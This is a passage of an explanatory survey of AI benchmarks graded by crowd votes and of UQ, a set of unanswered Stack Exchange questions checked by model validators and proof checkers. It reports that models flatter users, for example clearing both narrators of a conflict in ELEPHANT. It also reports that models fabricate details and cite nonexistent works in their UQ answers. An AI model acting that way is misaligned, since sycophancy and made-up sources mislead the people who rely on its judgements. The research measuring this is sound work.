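A lower loss is better. Suppose 60% of readers say NTA and 40% say YTA. A model that forecasts that split has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916 = 0.67. A model that forecasts 95/5 has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.051 + 0.4 × 2.996 = 1.23, nearly all of it from the 40% of readers whose verdict it gave a 5% probability.

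| Forecast (NTA/YTA) | Majority verdict right? | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 50/50 | Tie | 0.69 |
| 40/60 | No | 0.75 |
| 80/20 | Yes | 0.78 |
| 95/5 | Yes | 1.23 |

A benchmark that checked only the majority verdict would give full marks to the 95/5 forecast and none to the 40/60 forecast, although the 40/60 forecast is much closer to what readers thought.

Even a perfect forecast scores 0.67 here, and a perfect forecast of a 95/5 split scores 0.20, so a loss is hard to interpret without knowing the lowest possible value. Lourie and colleagues estimated that value by imagining a forecaster who knows how likely a random forum member is to give each verdict, but not who will comment. This forecaster would have a loss of 0.742 on the test posts. Their best model, a version of the 2019 language model RoBERTa, scored 1.030, and giving all five verdicts equal odds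 scores 1.609.

By that measure, RoBERTa gets about two-thirds of the way to the best possible score. But a model that ignored the story and always forecast the forum's overall shares (54.4% NTA, 29.8% YTA and 15.8% for the other three verdicts) would score about 1.13, so reading the story closed only about a quarter of the remaining gap. These figures are approximate because the overall shares give more weight to busy threads. The stories' length seems to be part of the difficulty. On pairs of short actions, such as putting parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs or asking a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library, RoBERTa was almost as good as people at picking the one that crowd workers found less ethical.

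The stored vote splits are also rough, because the median story has only eight verdicts. If 60% of the whole forum would say NTA, eight random readers will produce a YTA majority 17% of the time and a tie 23% of the time. A majority label from so few people would often differ from the forum's overall opinion.

Log loss treats the verdicts as unrelated categories, which doesn't suit survey answers that run from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". For those, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses a score based on how many steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. If everyone chose "agree" on a five-point scale, a model that always answers "strongly agree" is off by one step of a possible four and scores 0.75. One that always answers "strongly disagree" is off by three steps and scores 0.25.

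### Whether chatbots reproduce the disagreement

A chatbot normally gives one answer, so Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, asked each model about a post as many times as people had judged it. They then compared the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share, using 1,618 posts from the second half of 2024 with about 32 human verdicts each. The GPT models differed from the human share by 25 percentage points on average, the Claude models by 28, and a panel that mixed several models by 22. On posts where people divided almost evenly, the GPT models differed by about 34 points, because they often gave the same verdict almost every time, usually "acceptable". With 32 verdicts on each side, chance alone would produce a gap of about 10 points on such posts.

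The averages don't show which kinds of posts the models get wrong. A coin flip would call each post "acceptable" half the time, so its error is the distance between the human split and 50/50. Posts in Russo and colleagues' larger collection were spread almost evenly from total disagreement to total agreement. If the final set was too, a coin flip would miss by about 25 points on average, the same as the GPT models. But it would do well on divisive posts and badly on clear ones, the reverse of the models' pattern, so only the breakdown by level of agreement distinguishes them. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), which tested 25 models on everyday social situations, also found that many models came close to the maximum possible gap where people were most divided.

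*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) recommends two separate measures, one for whether a model identifies which questions divide people and one for whether it predicts the proportions correctly. A model that predicts an 80/20 split when the true split is 20/80 has the right amount of disagreement but the wrong majority answer.

Repeated sampling can also penalise answers that users might value. A model that always replied "acceptable, but many people would disagree" would do badly on Russo and colleagues' test, even though that reply is more informative than a verdict that changes from one attempt to the next.

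To keep models from relying on memorized threads, the team reworded every post and then discarded those that GPT-4o mini still recognized as coming from the forum. Only 7.2% remained, so the benchmark consists of the least typical posts. The team also kept only the YTA and NTA verdicts. They say these make up 98.6% of the total, but the shares they give for the two, 27% and 63%, add up to only 90%. In Scruples, the other three verdicts, which include those that blame both sides or neither, made up 15.8%.

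### AdvisorQA: advice ranked by votes

LifeProTips is a Reddit forum for practical advice, such as how to find out a girlfriend's ring size. *AdvisorQA* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,350 questions from it and from a sister forum that allows only unethical tips. The average question has 8.9 answers, with 164.2 upvotes between them. Unlike Scruples, AdvisorQA ranks the answers by votes and treats the top one as the most helpful.

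To grade new answers, the team trained a small language model on the rankings. It gives every answer a number, h, and treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. The chance of choosing a particular answer at each step is

exp(its h) / sum of exp(h) over all the answers still left

and the probability of the whole ranking is the product of these chances. If three answers have h values of 2, 1 and 0, the model gives that order a probability of 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49. Training adjusts the numbers to make the voters' real rankings more probable. At test time, the grader scores a model's advice together with four human answers, and the result is its rank among the five.

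Kim and colleagues checked how often different graders could pick the answer with more votes:

| Grader | Top answer against second | Top answer against last |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.0% | 66.3% |
| Grader trained on the rankings | 57.5% | 66.6% |
| People | 66.7% | 83.3% |

People usually agreed with the voters about the best and worst answers, which is good evidence that votes reflect something other readers value. They disagreed with the voters about the top two a third of the time, so the exact order of good answers shouldn't count for much. The trained grader also beat guessing on the top two, but by less than half as much as people did. It did worse when trained on full rankings instead of five answers per thread. Kim and colleagues attribute this to "first mover advantage", the head start that early answers get, which also distorts votes on technical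 sites.

The grader's accuracy was measured on human-written answers, but AdvisorQA uses it to score machine-written ones, on which Rosset and colleagues' vote-trained grader failed. Kim and colleagues also had people rate advice from models trained on their data, and those ratings improved. But which training method looked better depended on the judge. The method that directly optimised the team's own grader's scores did better with that grader, the other did better with GPT-4, and human ratings rose equally for both.

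This is partly because the graders reward different qualities. When only the trained grader was right, annotators mostly said the winning advice was more empathetic, practical or creative. When only GPT-4 was right, they mentioned ethics, readability and constructiveness.

### ELEPHANT: using the forum to detect flattery

A forum's verdict can also help show whether a model tells people what they want to hear. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used 4,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in the first version of the ELEPHANT benchmark. The top comment blamed the poster in half of them and cleared the poster in the rest. On average, eight models cleared the poster in 42% of the cases where the top comment blamed the poster.

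A single comment is a weak answer key because a post that split readers 60/40 counts the same as a unanimous one. A model that sides with the 40% can therefore appear to be flattering the poster. Cheng and colleagues call the forum's judgements an imperfect proxy. A low error rate on blamed posters can also come from harshness. When the models could answer only YTA or NTA, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly cleared 18% of blamed posters but blamed 47% of those the forum had cleared. GPT-4o wrongly cleared 52% and wrongly blamed 5%. The gap between GPT-4o's two error rates is too large to be random, but it could mean that the model is lenient with everyone.

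The final version, *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has a better test. GPT-4o retold 1,591 posts in which the forum had sided with the poster, this time from the other person's point of view. A model with consistent values should blame one of the two narrators. Eleven models cleared both in 48% of cases on average, ranging from 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini to 68% for Llama 3 8B. GPT-5 cleared both in 22%. The test uses the forum's verdict only to choose clear-cut conflicts, so the result depends much less on whether the forum's readers are good judges.

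Two problems remain. The models had to answer YTA or NTA, so one that thought nobody was at fault had to answer NTA to both narrators. The retellings were also often incomplete. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a five-week course project, found that 52% of them had lost important details. If a retelling leaves out what the wrongdoer did, a fair judge could clear both sides. Using only the faithful retellings lowered the measured rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

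ELEPHANT also compares how models and people respond to posters whom the forum blamed. Models were on average 46 percentage points more likely than people to comfort the poster, avoid direct guidance or accept the poster's view of events. Some of that gap probably reflects the bluntness of a forum where people come to pass judgement.

### Matching one community's preferences

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) describes a way to train models to write replies that suit a particular community, without asking anyone to label examples. Software converts each of the community's existing replies to a list of numbers, and similar replies get similar lists. A new reply scores well if its list is close to those of many replies that the community accepted in similar conversations. On pairs of Reddit replies, this method picked the one with more votes 57% to 72% of the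 time, depending on the forum, compared with 65% to 80% for a model trained on votes. It did better when the vote was more lopsided.

The team then used the method on eating disorder support groups and on Russian-language groups that document a conflict, neither of which has preference labels. It used judge models to compare the results, and tested the judges on 200 examples. In each, three experts compared a model's reply with a real member's for relevance and authenticity. The combined verdict of three judge models, each asked three times, matched the expert majority in 78.4% of cases.

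Gerard and Volkova conclude that the judges are no less reliable than one more expert, which seems about right. The experts' agreement was moderate (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46). If they chose each side about equally often, any two agreed roughly 73% of the time, and a fourth expert would match the majority of the other three 73% to 79% of the time. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), which collected 25 ratings per item, found that automatic ratings tracked human ones much less closely where people disagreed. A single agreement figure can hide this difference, as He and colleagues showed for software tasks.

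The 78.4% figure also doesn't measure whether the advice is good. A reply can sound like a post from an eating disorder forum and still make someone's illness worse. Gerard and Volkova acknowledge that their method reproduces a community's harmful norms along with its other norms.

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tests whether models can predict the preferences of 6,919 Reddit communities. Each of its 12,149 items has a description of the community, a post and about four comments. The best of 17 models, DeepSeek-V3, identified the community's favourite comment 40.3% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. Models did worse on small communities.

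A second task asks for the whole split of votes, which Reddit doesn't publish. A comment's net score of 5 could mean 10 upvotes and 5 downvotes, or 100 and 95. Lin and Wei estimate the missing numbers from the share of upvotes on the original post. But that share is the same for every comment in the thread, so two comments with equal net scores get equal estimates even if one was far more controversial. A model can also score well while rarely matching the community's top choice. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the estimated splits on the main distance measure, yet its top choice matched the community's only 9.6% of the time. It probably spread its forecasts almost evenly, and an even spread is never very far off.

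### What votes are evidence of

Kim and colleagues argue that votes are the best available measure of good advice because helpfulness depends on personal values, and a few hired annotators would impose their own. A forum with millions of users collects far more opinions, and the researchers' human check suggests that other people also like the advice voters favour.

One objection to scoring answers by votes is that the votes reflect only the people who cast them. Gerard and Volkova point out that silent readers, people who have left and members with little power don't shape what a community appears to accept, although models trained on its judgements will affect them. Kim and colleagues concede that LifeProTips doesn't represent the world's values and that training on majority opinion can erase minority preferences. More votes reduce random error, but if most voters are young Americans, a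 thousand more of them will repeat the same bias.

Those who favour votes can reply that every answer key has this problem, and that three experts are a much smaller and narrower group than a forum. They can also limit their claim to predicting how a forum would divide, as Lourie and colleagues do. Researchers can check that prediction whatever they think of the forum. This defence works for Scruples, which warns against applying one community's norms to another, but less well for AdvisorQA, which calls its score helpfulness.

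If votes can't settle which opinion is best, a benchmark could reward answers that represent the range of opinion. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this requires measuring both coverage, the share of people's views that the answer includes, and validity, the share of the answer's views that people hold. If people hold four views and an answer lists six, including three of those four, its coverage is 75% and its validity 50%. If only coverage counted, a model could score well by listing every view it could generate. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which extracts individual opinions from crowd discussions, groups similar ones and uses a model to check which groups an answer expresses. These groups are similar to FreshStack's nuggets, except that they can contradict each other.

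But the list of views still comes from whoever took part, and someone asking whether to apologise to a sister may want a recommendation more than a range of opinions. The grading instructions can also affect which kind of answer scores higher. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the judge in one benchmark, OP-Bench, estimates whether a single user would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which favours one-sided answers. The researchers changed the prompt to ask whether the answer contains at least one view that matches the user's. The change is reasonable, but it also favours their own models, some of which they had trained to present several views.

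Another option is to grade only the facts and the reasoning. For the ring question, a grader could check whether a suggested way of measuring would give the right size. ELEPHANT's paired stories test reasoning in a similar way, since a grader can notice that a model has cleared both sides without knowing who was wrong. But this approach ignores much of what people want from advice, including the empathy and creativity that LifeProTips voters seem to reward. It can also miss flattery. A reply that comforts a poster who behaved badly may contain no false statements, and a grader who sees only the poster's side would have no reason to mark it down.

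## UQ: questions that nobody has answered

In most of the benchmarks above, the accepted answer caused problems because it was wrong, out of date or only one of several that work. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), based mainly at Stanford University, collected 500 Stack Exchange questions that had no answers at all. A model can't have memorized an accepted answer to these questions, and a valid answer can't be marked wrong for differing from a reference answer. But graders have no reference answer to compare a model's answer with.

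### From three million questions to 500

UQ started with about three million unanswered questions on 80 sites and cut them to 33,916 with fixed rules. A question had to be at least two years old, have no answers, and rank in the top tenth of its site's unanswered questions by votes. The minimum was 200 to 2,000 views and 5 to 75 net upvotes, depending on the site. The rules also excluded questions with images, with "why" in the title, or with tags such as "advice" and "recommendation".

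GPT-4o then tried to answer each remaining question, and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, assessed the question and the attempt three times. A question stayed only if o4-mini's estimates averaged 40% or less for the chance that the attempt was correct, and 70% or less for the chance that experts could solve the question. All three times, o4-mini also had to judge the question clear, answerable in principle, and likely to have an answer that was "objective and verifiable". Its instructions excluded requests for opinions, preferences or reasons, and anything that people couldn't mark without debate. That left 7,685 questions, from which the team chose 500. On several large sites, the team took the questions with the most votes, including the top 200 from MathOverflow, a forum for research mathematicians.

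| Stage | All | Science | Technology | Life and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the fixed rules | 33,916 | 21,344 | 8,994 | 2,922 |
| After the model's check | 7,685 | 6,167 | 152 | 1,330 |
| Final set | 500 | 395 | 52 | 35 |

The model's check kept 29% of the science questions and less than 2% of the technology ones. Nie and colleagues don't report which criterion caused the difference. GPT-4o may have answered many of the technology questions, or o4-mini may have found them unclear without details of the asker's computer. The resulting benchmark is largely maths, with 308 of its 500 questions from MathOverflow and its sister site Mathematics, and 21 from Stack Overflow.

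Some of the questions may have gone unanswered only because the right person never saw them. The team solved one by finding a website that described a half-remembered comic about astronauts on one of Jupiter's moons, and a Stack Exchange user solved another.

### Checking an answer without a reference

Nie and colleagues call their graders validators, because the aim is to weed out wrong answers, not to prove that an answer is right. The main validator puts each answer through three checks:

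1. A model reads only the answer and guesses what the question was. A judge model then compares the guess with the real question, which exposes answers that drifted off the subject.
2. The judge looks for factual errors and faulty logic.
3. The judge works out at least part of a solution for itself, then decides whether the answer solves the whole problem. It must reject partial answers and answers that merely call the problem open.

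The judge gives three verdicts at each stage, and the answer moves on only if all three are favourable.

A judge can find a real error this way. One of o3's proofs included the claim that any bounded continuous function can be matched as closely as one likes, everywhere at once, by functions that are zero outside a bounded region. The validator rejected the proof because this claim fails for the function that equals 1 everywhere.

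### The test on Humanity's Last Exam

To measure the validators, the team needed questions with known answers. It took 500 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and had five models answer 100 each. Only 65 of the 500 answers were correct. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that Nie and colleagues report:

| Validator | Answers passed | Correct among them | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa |
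|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, plain prompt | 445 | 59 | 21.6% | 0.01 |
| o3, plain prompt | 246 | 51 | 58.1% | 0.15 |
| o3, three checks | 71 | 22 | 81.7% | 0.22 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three checks, both must agree | 40 | 16 | 85.4% | 0.23 |
| Rejecting every answer | 0 | 0 | 87.0% | 0 |

When a plain prompt asked whether an answer was correct, Claude accepted nearly all of the answers, although nearly all of them were wrong. The best combination reached 85.4% accuracy, but a validator that rejected all 500 answers would have reached 87%. Only 40% of the answers that the combination accepted were correct, and it found only 24.6% of the correct ones. Its kappa of 0.23 is a fairer summary of its performance than its accuracy.

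The 40% is low mainly because correct answers were rare. The combination passed only 5.5% of the wrong answers, but there were 435 of them, so 24 got through, more than the 16 correct ones. If θ is the share of answers that are correct, the share of passed answers that are correct is

θ × sensitivity / (θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity))

Here sensitivity is 0.246 and specificity is 0.945. The same validator would look very different on easier or harder questions:

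| Share of all answers that are correct | Share of passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 82% |
| 13% (this test) | 40% |
| 2% | 8% |

Unanswered questions are probably closer to the bottom row.

Making a validator stricter doesn't reliably help. When o3 judged each answer five times and a majority was enough, it found 37 of the 65 correct answers, and 25.9% of the answers it passed were right. When all five verdicts had to agree, it found only nine, and the share that were right rose only to 26.5%. Extra votes remove random mistakes, but not the ones a judge makes every time. Different models can share mistakes too. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 judge models graded the same outputs, and all 14 missed the same 26% of the invalid ones, so even requiring a unanimous vote would have let those through.

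Nie and colleagues also ranked the five answering models with six validators of different strengths. Four of the five came first under at least one validator. The strongest validator produced the correct ranking, but on unanswered questions nobody would know which ranking to believe. Nie's team therefore does not rank models by pass rate on UQ and counts only answers that people have confirmed. At TREC, automatic grading ranked systems much more reliably, but the graders there had lists of facts to check.

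### What people found

The team then had eight models answer UQ's questions and screened the answers with o3 and the three checks. The highest pass rate was 15%, by OpenAI's o3-pro, though that figure is now outdated. Answers to 144 questions passed. Experts or the original askers checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10. Many of the wrong answers cited works that don't exist, which the validator missed because it couldn't search the web.

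So 11% of the checked questions had a correct answer, whereas 31% of the answers that the same validator passed on the exam were correct. The 11% may be too low, because an answer is easier to prove wrong than right, so wrong answers were more likely to get a verdict. The total of 10 may also be too low, because the validator rejected 42 of 64 correct answers on the exam, and the team doesn't report a systematic check of the answers the validator rejected on UQ.

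The formula from StackEval's case can't correct these figures using the exam results, because the validator's error rates were different on UQ. On the exam, it passed 11% of the wrong answers. On UQ, it passed none of GPT-4o's 500 answers and six of Claude Sonnet 3.7's, so it must have passed a much smaller share of wrong answers there, at least from the weaker models.

The human verdicts aren't fully consistent either. Someone on the Science Fiction & Fantasy site asked for the title of a story in which a man wakes to find that society has collapsed. The model o3-pro named Wilson Tucker's *The Year of the Quiet Sun* but invented some details, including the book's length, and the reviewer marked the answer incorrect. The team had posted the answer on the site, which doesn't allow AI-generated answers, and it was deleted. A person then posted the same title, citing the model's answer, and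 the asker accepted that person's answer.

Reviewers also judged an answer to a maths question correct, though borderline, that explained that the main question was still open. The asker noted that much of the answer repeated points from the comments, so a thread without answers can still help a model that has seen it. Yet reviewers judged two answers to computer science questions incorrect, largely because the answers said that nobody knew. Other reviewers might have reached a total slightly above or below 10.

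### The platform since 2025

The team built a website where anyone can read the models' answers and rate them for correctness, and where developers can submit new ones. It hoped that experts would take part for public credit or because they found the answers instructive. The site's *About Unsolved Questions* page lists 10 questions that models have solved, and its latest news item is the paper's release in August 2025. The leaderboard has nine models, all from 2025. GPT-5 has the highest pass rate, 17.6%, but it has no confirmed answers and ranks below DeepSeek R1, which has a pass rate of 2.2% and one confirmed answer. This is most likely because few people, if any, have checked GPT-5's 88 passing answers.

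No 2026 model appears on the leaderboard, and nobody seems to have published results for one on these 500 questions, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to how well AI can now answer them. Most of UQ is mathematics, and AI has become much better at mathematics since those results. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). In July, AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. According to *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), others had verified it by the next morning. Current models could probably solve many more than 10 of UQ's questions.

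People can still grade such work by hand, but it takes many graders. For the First Proof test, 30 mathematicians met at Harvard in June 2026 to mark AI solutions to ten problems, and they gave passing grades on seven (Johnson 2026, in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*).

### Where a proof checker can take over

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. It dates to 2013, according to Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Someone writes the question as a precise statement in Lean, and a person or a model writes the proof in the same language. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows. It accepts any valid proof, whatever method it uses, so a grader needs no reference answer.

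*Formal Conjectures* (2026), led by Google DeepMind, applies this to unsolved problems. It has 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems, including some from MathOverflow. In the first runs, three Google systems solved none of a fixed set of 100 open problems. Since then, 17 of the 100 have moved to the solved list. Thirteen have a formal proof, one follows from another new result, and three had already been settled in earlier publications. The collection already contained the Jacobian conjecture when AI found the counterexample, so a formal proof could confirm the result against a statement written before the counterexample was known.

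The remaining risk is that the Lean statement doesn't match the question. One UQ question is whether you can colour the plane in two colours so that every disc of radius 1 is exactly half one colour and half the other. Suppose someone translating it into Lean writes "some disc" instead of "every disc". A model could then prove the statement by colouring the left half of the plane red and the right half blue, and choosing a disc centred on the border. Lean would accept the proof, but the original question would still be open.

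Such mistakes are common. The project has corrected 291 statements that didn't match their authors' intended meaning. In an audit of another set of 100 problems that weren't open, at least 14 differed from their source. Three of these were easier than intended, and four were impossible to prove as written. So when a proof or disproof of an open problem appears, people still read the statement, which is usually far less work than reading the whole proof.

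Translating a proof into Lean can also be hard. The system in *LeanMarathon* (2026) translated the proofs in two research papers, which took 258 lemmas and theorems, while a commercial system failed on both after tens of hours. Developers can avoid this step if their models write the proof in Lean from the start.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a collection of unsolved problems chosen so that an ordinary program can check a proposed solution. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows of plus and minus ones in which any two rows match in exactly half their places. The grid is very hard to find, but a computer can compare the rows in moments. In August 2026, Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by AI, after a team of three people and Anthropic's Claude found one. But a checking program, like DS-1000's tests, can miss correct solutions. Epoch AI removed two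 other problems because their programs might have done so.

Proof checking could replace the validators for at most about 70% of UQ, the 349 questions from MathOverflow, Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science. The true share is smaller, because some of these questions ask for more than a proof. The one with the most votes asks how to prove a known theorem without prime ideals, a standard tool in algebra. Lean could confirm that a new proof is valid, but a mathematician might still have to decide whether it used prime ideals indirectly. Another asks for a more elementary way to calculate an integral whose value the asker already knows.

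Physics questions are harder still. Lean could check the algebra in an answer about the temperature of a planet orbiting a black hole, but not whether the simplifying assumptions are reasonable. It can't help with UQ questions such as what IBM called its internal specification language in the 1980s, or whether social animals adapt their calls for a deaf member of the group. Those answers depend on documents and observations, so a grader needs to look up sources, which UQ's validators can't do. The best judge of an answer that identifies a half-remembered novel is usually the person who asked, if they still visit the site.
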